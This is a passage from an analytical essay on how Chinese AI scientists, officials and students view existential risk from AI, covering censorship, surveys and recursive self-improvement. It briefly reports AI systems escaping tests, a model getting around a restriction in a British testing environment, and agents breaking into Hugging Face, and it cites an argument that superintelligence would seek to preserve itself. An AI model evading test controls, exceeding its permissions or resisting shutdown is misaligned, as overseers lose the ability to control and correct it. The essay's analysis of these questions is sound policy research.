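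A document from CnAISDA, the association that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, fits this pattern. Singer and colleagues reproduce the English and Chinese versions of the proposals it presented in Paris in 2025. The English version calls for joint efforts against "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation". The Chinese version keeps a reference to "catastrophic or existential risks" to humanity (灾难性或生存性风险) but drops the manipulation of public opinion, which governments can do too, and mentions only making and spreading false information (制作与传播虚假信息). The omission may have been a translator's shortcut, but the translators of the Oxford statement had similarly softened a phrase about AI disempowering institutions.

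Scientists also rarely criticise Chinese companies by name. Zhou complained to regulators about companies that add safety measures too late, but Trivium's report on his article names none of them. Hu and the TC260 drafters describe models that broke out of tests without naming the developers. When officials name a culprit, they choose an American one, as Zhong did.

A Chinese example was available in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot, got around a restriction in a British testing environment, according to Reuters. Academics everywhere avoid attacking companies that employ their students or fund their laboratories, so fear of the state need not be the reason for leaving it out. DeepSeek has been fairly frank about the technology itself. Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that calls the behaviour of AI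 agents potentially "untrustworthy".

### How censorship and self-censorship work

Censored posts leave little trace, so researchers have to collect posts before censors delete them. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) did this on nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, then checked which posts had disappeared. Posts that criticised the government survived about as often as others, but posts that might bring people together for protests or other collective action were much more likely to disappear.

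On this evidence, a lecture about extinction should be safer than a campaign to close a data centre. But the posts date from before Xi came to power, and censorship has become stricter since. The study also provides little evidence about what people decided not to write.

The authorities rarely publish an exact list of what is forbidden, so writers censor themselves by guessing. A professor who guesses wrong could lose a grant, a committee seat or permission to travel, and gains little by being slightly bolder than colleagues. Editors make similar guesses, and each person who handles a text may remove a little more to be safe. The DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu made such a guess in front of his readers when he broke off his remarks on communism.

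Scholars measure this gap with list experiments, in which people report how many statements on a list are true for them but not which ones. In a survey of 1,000 people, for example, 500 chosen at random might read three harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot at work". The other 500 would read the same three plus a sensitive one, "China should slow down its own AI development."

If the first group's average is 1.5 and the second's is 1.9, the extra statement must account for the difference of 0.4, so about 40 percent of people agree with it, though nobody knows which ones. If only 15 percent agree when asked directly, the difference of 25 percentage points is an estimate of self-censorship.

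Political scientists have used this method in China to study support for the party. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments in an online survey of about 2,000 people. Support was 24.5 to 26.5 points lower in the list experiments than in answers to direct questions. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90 percent of respondents said they supported the party when asked directly, but support was only 50 to 70 percent in list experiments.

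These results suggest that many people in China hide political opinions even in surveys that promise anonymity. But the results may overstate how many do, because people who skim a longer list can miss an item that is true for them. Missed items lower the count, and in these surveys a lower count looks like hidden opposition to the party.

Neither study shows what Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin leaves unsaid. Both surveyed citizens about the party, not about AI. Senior scientists have more to lose than most people, but they also have more protection and better information about what officials will accept. The method also needs large samples. If individual totals in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.9, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9²/500 + 0.9²/500), or about 11 percentage points. With 25 scientists in each group it would be about 50 points, so an estimate of 40 percent could not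 be distinguished from zero. Even with a large sample, a list experiment estimates an average for a group, so it could not show whether a particular professor was hiding something.

### Does CnAISDA protect its members?

CnAISDA gives some of these scientists an official platform. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Fu Ying has said it was "established with government support", though Singer and colleagues could not determine which part of the government provided that support.

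The best date for CnAISDA's launch is February 2025, when it made its public debut in Paris at an event alongside the AI Action Summit. The first known public mention was in September 2024, when Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that included the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is close to the association's present Chinese name. The "Chinese AI Safety Network" that Zeng announced in June 2024 is a separate body.

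The network could protect its members by making their warnings part of official business. Its launch proposals include warning systems for AI that poses existential risks, so a member who raises the subject is promoting a position a government-backed body has already adopted. Singer and colleagues think the network has given worried experts more political influence. They see a possible sign of this in the official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session, which mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges".

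However, most of its work is aimed at foreign audiences. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, did not test models, and seemed to have a website only in English. In her South China Morning Post article announcing it, Fu also defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. Her argument helped Chinese industry, but Yao and Zhang later signed the London statement, which called for particular caution with open-source models.

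The boldest warnings also came before a network existed to protect the speakers. Zeng spoke about extinction at the UN in 2023. At the government-backed World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, according to Singer and colleagues. This was two months before the first framework and seven months before CnAISDA's launch. Famous scientists like Yao, who has a Turing Award and a letter from Xi, evidently did not need CnAISDA's protection, though it may matter more to younger researchers without such standing.

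## What Chinese researchers and students say they believe

A scientist who never mentions extinction may not expect it. If most Chinese researchers think this way, we don't need censorship to explain why they sound calmer than the people who sign IDAIS statements. The best test would be an anonymous Chinese-language survey asking AI researchers in China how likely they think loss of control is, but a search found none from 2025 or 2026. The available evidence comes from a public opinion poll, one professor's account of opinion in China, a worldwide survey with a few hundred respondents in China, and a 2024 survey of students.

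### The most recent evidence

The Chinese public is among the most optimistic in the world about AI. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. The figures come from The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026), which New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) excerpts.

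The newspaper suggests that the difference may reflect how each country has deployed AI and how its government and business leaders have talked about it. If so, sincere belief and state control overlap as explanations, since people can sincerely hold opinions that official media helped form. The question was also about the overall balance, and someone who expects large benefits can still fear a small chance of catastrophe.

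The newest evidence on researchers' views comes from 25 interviews held in August and September 2025. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes these interviews, which were about AI that designs better AI, which designs better AI still, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Krueger also spoke on the Sanders panel.

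One of the 25 was a professor at a university in China who had written about an intelligence explosion on the social media platform Weibo and found that "people don't think it's possible". The professor described readers disagreeing but did not mention any posts disappearing. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". This is one person's impression, and Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative.

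The interviews showed a similar split in the West. Everyone interviewed at the leading companies said they discussed self-improving AI with colleagues, while academics were much more sceptical. One doctoral student said that people who raise the subject at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The leading companies in the study were all American-owned, so the Chinese scepticism the professor described may have less to do with China than with working outside those companies.

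O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked a far larger group, 4,260 researchers around the world, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected the answers in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026. Only 3 percent of those who answered named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) or jobs (7 percent).

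Respondents named only their greatest worry, so the result leaves out anyone who ranked extinction second. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control", at 4 percent, separately from existential risk, although it is close to what the IDAIS signatories mean by loss of control. The worldwide figure is also a poor guide to China, because only about 8 percent of those who gave a country, or roughly 300 people, worked there. If they had named existential risk three times as often as everyone else, the worldwide figure would have risen by only about half a percentage point. The survey was in English, so it also missed researchers who work only in Chinese.

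### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

The most detailed survey from China itself is older. In April 2024, a month after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua and half at Peking University. Some of China's best-known signatories work at these universities: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue at Tsinghua, and Huang Tiejun at Peking University.

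| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19.0% |
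| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% | 17.5% |

Half the students expected AI to become more intelligent than people, but only 17 percent thought it could threaten humanity. So at least 32 percent shared the signatories' expectation of smarter machines but did not agree that they would be a threat.

Americans seemed more worried. In a YouGov poll a year earlier, 17 percent of adults thought it "very likely" that AI would cause human extinction, and another 27 percent thought it "somewhat likely". But that poll covered adults of all kinds, and students at Harvard and Stanford might have answered more like the Chinese sample.

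The survey's best-known result is the 60.7 percent who disagreed with the statement in the fourth row, which is cited as evidence that Chinese students think safety depends on cooperation with the United States. That is the natural reading, but a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries did would also have disagreed. The figures in the body of the original are correct, but its summary misprints this one as 7 percent and the support for regulation as 31 percent.

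In one of two rankings of their worries, the students put misaligned AI last among the most likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put it last in a similar poll.

The students most often chose surveillance or loss of privacy as the AI risk that concerned them most, with 26.6 percent of first choices. Existential risk came second and misinformation third, but the two switched places when Corvino and Li counted the full rankings instead of only first choices. Students who thought AI was unlikely to destroy humanity could still consider that outcome one of the worst things it might cause.

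The students' answer about surveillance contrasts with senior scientists' silence about how China's own government might misuse AI. The question didn't mention the government, and companies collect personal data too, so students could choose this answer without accusing anyone. Even so, educated people in China evidently worry about surveillance.

### How frank the answers were

Corvino and Li recruited students on each university's "treehole" (树洞), an online board open only to current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan. The answers were supposed to be anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so a cautious student might have doubted that they were.

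The most popular answers, which favoured optimism, regulation and international cooperation, were also ones that officials would like. If students had exaggerated by about 25 percentage points, as people did about the party in the list experiments, 60 percent would still favour regulation, but only about 36 percent would doubt that AI can be safe without cooperation. The actual error may be different, but the result about cooperation is clearly less reliable than the one about regulation. Polls in the United States have also found majorities for regulation, from 55 to 82 percent depending on the wording, which makes that result more believable.

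Fear probably affected answers about extinction less, because China had no clear official position on it in April 2024. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem, because students who answer a paid survey on a campus message board may differ from those who don't. The usual margin of error for a sample this size, about 3 points, covers only chance. Corvino and Li warn against applying the results to the rest of China.

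The students also gave these answers more than two years ago, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before Xi spoke of loss of control. A new survey might find more concern, partly because concern has become safer to express.

### Do Chinese researchers expect AGI later?

Older surveys suggest that Chinese researchers expect powerful AI sooner than researchers elsewhere do, contrary to the common explanation that they are calm about AI risk because they think such AI is a long way off. In 2016, researchers with undergraduate degrees from China gave a median of 28 years until AI reached human level, while those with American degrees gave 76, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In a 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), those who had studied in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else.

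Both surveys grouped researchers by where they had studied, and many had since moved abroad. In a poll cited by Corvino and Li, Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI questioned students and scholars in China. Seventy-six percent thought "strong AI" was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. Corvino and Li also report that around 90 percent expected it only after 2120, but this figure is so far from the other surveys' results that it may be a mistake.

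A newer argument that AGI will arrive slowly is based on how it will be built. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian's spring 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, describes a view that many Chinese scientists and company heads share. In this view, developers first build a model that handles language and images, then add a "world model", which predicts how the physical world will respond to an action. They then give the system a body, and it learns from the results of what it does. Robots learn more slowly than software can rewrite itself, so progress by this route would take years rather than months.

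Qian points out that the theory suits China, which has plenty of factories but is short of advanced chips. If AGI depends on robots, the chip shortage matters less. People may sincerely believe the theory and also find it convenient.

The belief that AI must learn from the physical world is a weak reason for calm, though. Qian names Yao, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen among those who hold it, and all three have warned about losing control of AI. This slower route leaves more time to prepare, but it still leads to a machine that can act in the world.

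### A tool for development

A second reason concerns priorities more than forecasts. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, says that getting AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, contrasts China's practical development problems with an American interest in philosophical questions about superhuman existence. Qian thinks the government supports robots mainly because China has a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce.

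For people who think this way, delay also does harm. Corvino and Li note that some observers see Western "AI doomerism" as a First World preoccupation, or even as an attempt to hold developing countries back. Someone could accept the signatories' estimate of the danger and still oppose a pause because they give more weight to poverty or to falling behind. Competition has worried Chinese researchers for some time. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey in which respondents educated in China rated the risks of US-China competition in AI at 2.26 out of 3, compared with 1.59 for those educated in Europe.

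Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that countries and companies define AI risk in ways that serve their own interests. In Dong's account, Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies essential partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics, where they have regulatory experience. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. The IDAIS scientists used the same phrase in the title of their Venice statement.

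Dong asks why, if the threat is truly existential, humanity can't unite even to survive. But countries have often failed to cooperate against dangers that nobody disputed, and we can't judge whether a warning is true by knowing why someone gave it. Dong accepts that the risks, however people define them, need solid research and safeguards. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua reposted the article, so the signatories' own institutions evidently tolerate this kind of doubt.

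### Scholars who take superintelligence seriously

The view of AI as a tool also has critics in China. In June 2026 a team of mostly philosophers and ethicists at Fudan University prepared a report for the World AI Conference, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026). They argue that people overlook the distinctive danger of advanced AI because they think of it as an ordinary tool. They also reject the idea that superintelligence is just the next step after AGI, arguing that a superintelligence would act for itself and try to preserve itself.

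They call the risk "existential", but unlike the IDAIS signatories, they mainly mean changes in what it means to be human and how people live, and only secondarily extinction. They propose a kind of contract between people and machines. A monitoring system would watch for ethical conflicts, suspend any it could not resolve and refer them to people for a decision. They don't explain convincingly why a superintelligence would keep to the contract, the problem that worries Zeng.

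Other scholars have used "existential" in the more usual sense. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by experts and officials in both countries. They quote computer scientists at Peking University who predicted in a paper that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. In 2020 Fang Binxing, a computer scientist who helped build China's internet censorship system, warned of disaster if AI came to defend its own "right to survive". In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI to nuclear technology and said that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium.

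Wasil and Durgin conclude that experts in the two countries share many fears, and they attribute the fear of extinction in China to an "influential minority" of scholars. They searched for terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and looked for people who acknowledged extreme dangers, so they would have missed anyone who didn't think the subject was worth discussing. Their collection therefore can't show how many of these experts' colleagues agree with them.

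The idea has since reached Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, which warned on 16 November 2026 that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong essay, reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi did not call for slowing down. But a student who now tells a pollster that AI could end humanity is agreeing with the party's journal, so any pressure to give a politically safe answer may now encourage that response instead of discouraging it.

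### Eric Xu's argument

On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Huawei's Eric Xu offered a different reason for Chinese calm about AI risk. In remarks reported in English in Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he said American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. They may then perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. He suggested that the Chinese may need to speed up until they can "also feel the risks".

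Xu also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. The technology site IT Home, which summarised Huawei's record of the session for Chinese readers, quotes him as saying that people must at least make sure AI does good and not evil.

His premise is plausible. If working with stronger models makes people worry more, researchers at the leading companies should be more worried than academics, and Field and colleagues found that they were. But their participants also mentioned other causes, such as believers tending to join these companies and the companies gaining from exaggerating what their models can do. And in China, the best-known warnings come from professors such as Yao and Zeng, not from the engineers closest to the models.

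Xu's conclusion is much weaker, because Chinese developers can study American incidents without repeating them, and the state-run academy CAICT has reproduced some of the behaviour in tests. Huawei also has an interest in speed because it is China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training AI, and Xu said the same day that it could not make enough to meet demand.

Qian, who works at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). But in her essay months earlier, she had argued that foreigners underestimated how close Chinese laboratories were to self-improving AI because the laboratories described it in other words.

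One of her examples is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. In September 2025 it described a system that recorded how its AI agents used tools and fed those records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环) and reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither the institute nor MiniMax used the American term, "recursive self-improvement". Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating coding is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

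If she is right, some Chinese developers may already be close enough to face the risks Xu described, without thinking of their work in those terms. Her point also affects how to read the interviews and surveys, because a researcher could tell a pollster that an intelligence explosion is impossible while building a system that improves itself.

The vocabulary has changed quickly since then. In September 2026, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a report called "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement" (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). In November, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie called recursive self-improvement a critical route to AGI that also creates new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

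jacquesthibs writes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red line against unapproved self-improvement. A self-training model would not cross that line if people approved and assisted each step, but it would come much closer than anything Zhipu was building in 2024.

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That would explain how someone could pursue self-improving AI and still feel calm, because a machine that stops near the human level is much easier to control. It is only one observer's impression, though it fits the students who expected smarter machines and saw no threat.

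### Are the signatories typical?

The signatories are probably more worried about extinction than most AI researchers in China. Wasil and Durgin describe such people as a minority, the professor on Weibo met mostly disbelief, and few students at the signatories' own universities saw a threat to humanity. Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter, but only 27 percent of the people his own centre polled in China supported the proposed pause. All of this evidence suggests the same conclusion, though none of it comes from a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers.

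Western signatories are unusual too, since few researchers anywhere name existential risk as their greatest worry. Many researchers who are worried also dislike the proposed remedy. Field and colleagues found their participants divided over red lines, although nearly all wanted companies to be more open about their work. It would therefore be misleading to judge how worried China is relative to the West by comparing a signatory from one, such as Bengio or Yao, with an ordinary engineer from the other.

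Because of the selection effect, someone who knows China only through the IDAIS statements might overestimate how worried its researchers are. But that effect can't explain why the same person says different things in different places, as when Zhang Ya-Qin sounds more alarmed in an editorial than in an interview, or when Zeng asks for a halt in Washington and a slower pace in People's Daily.
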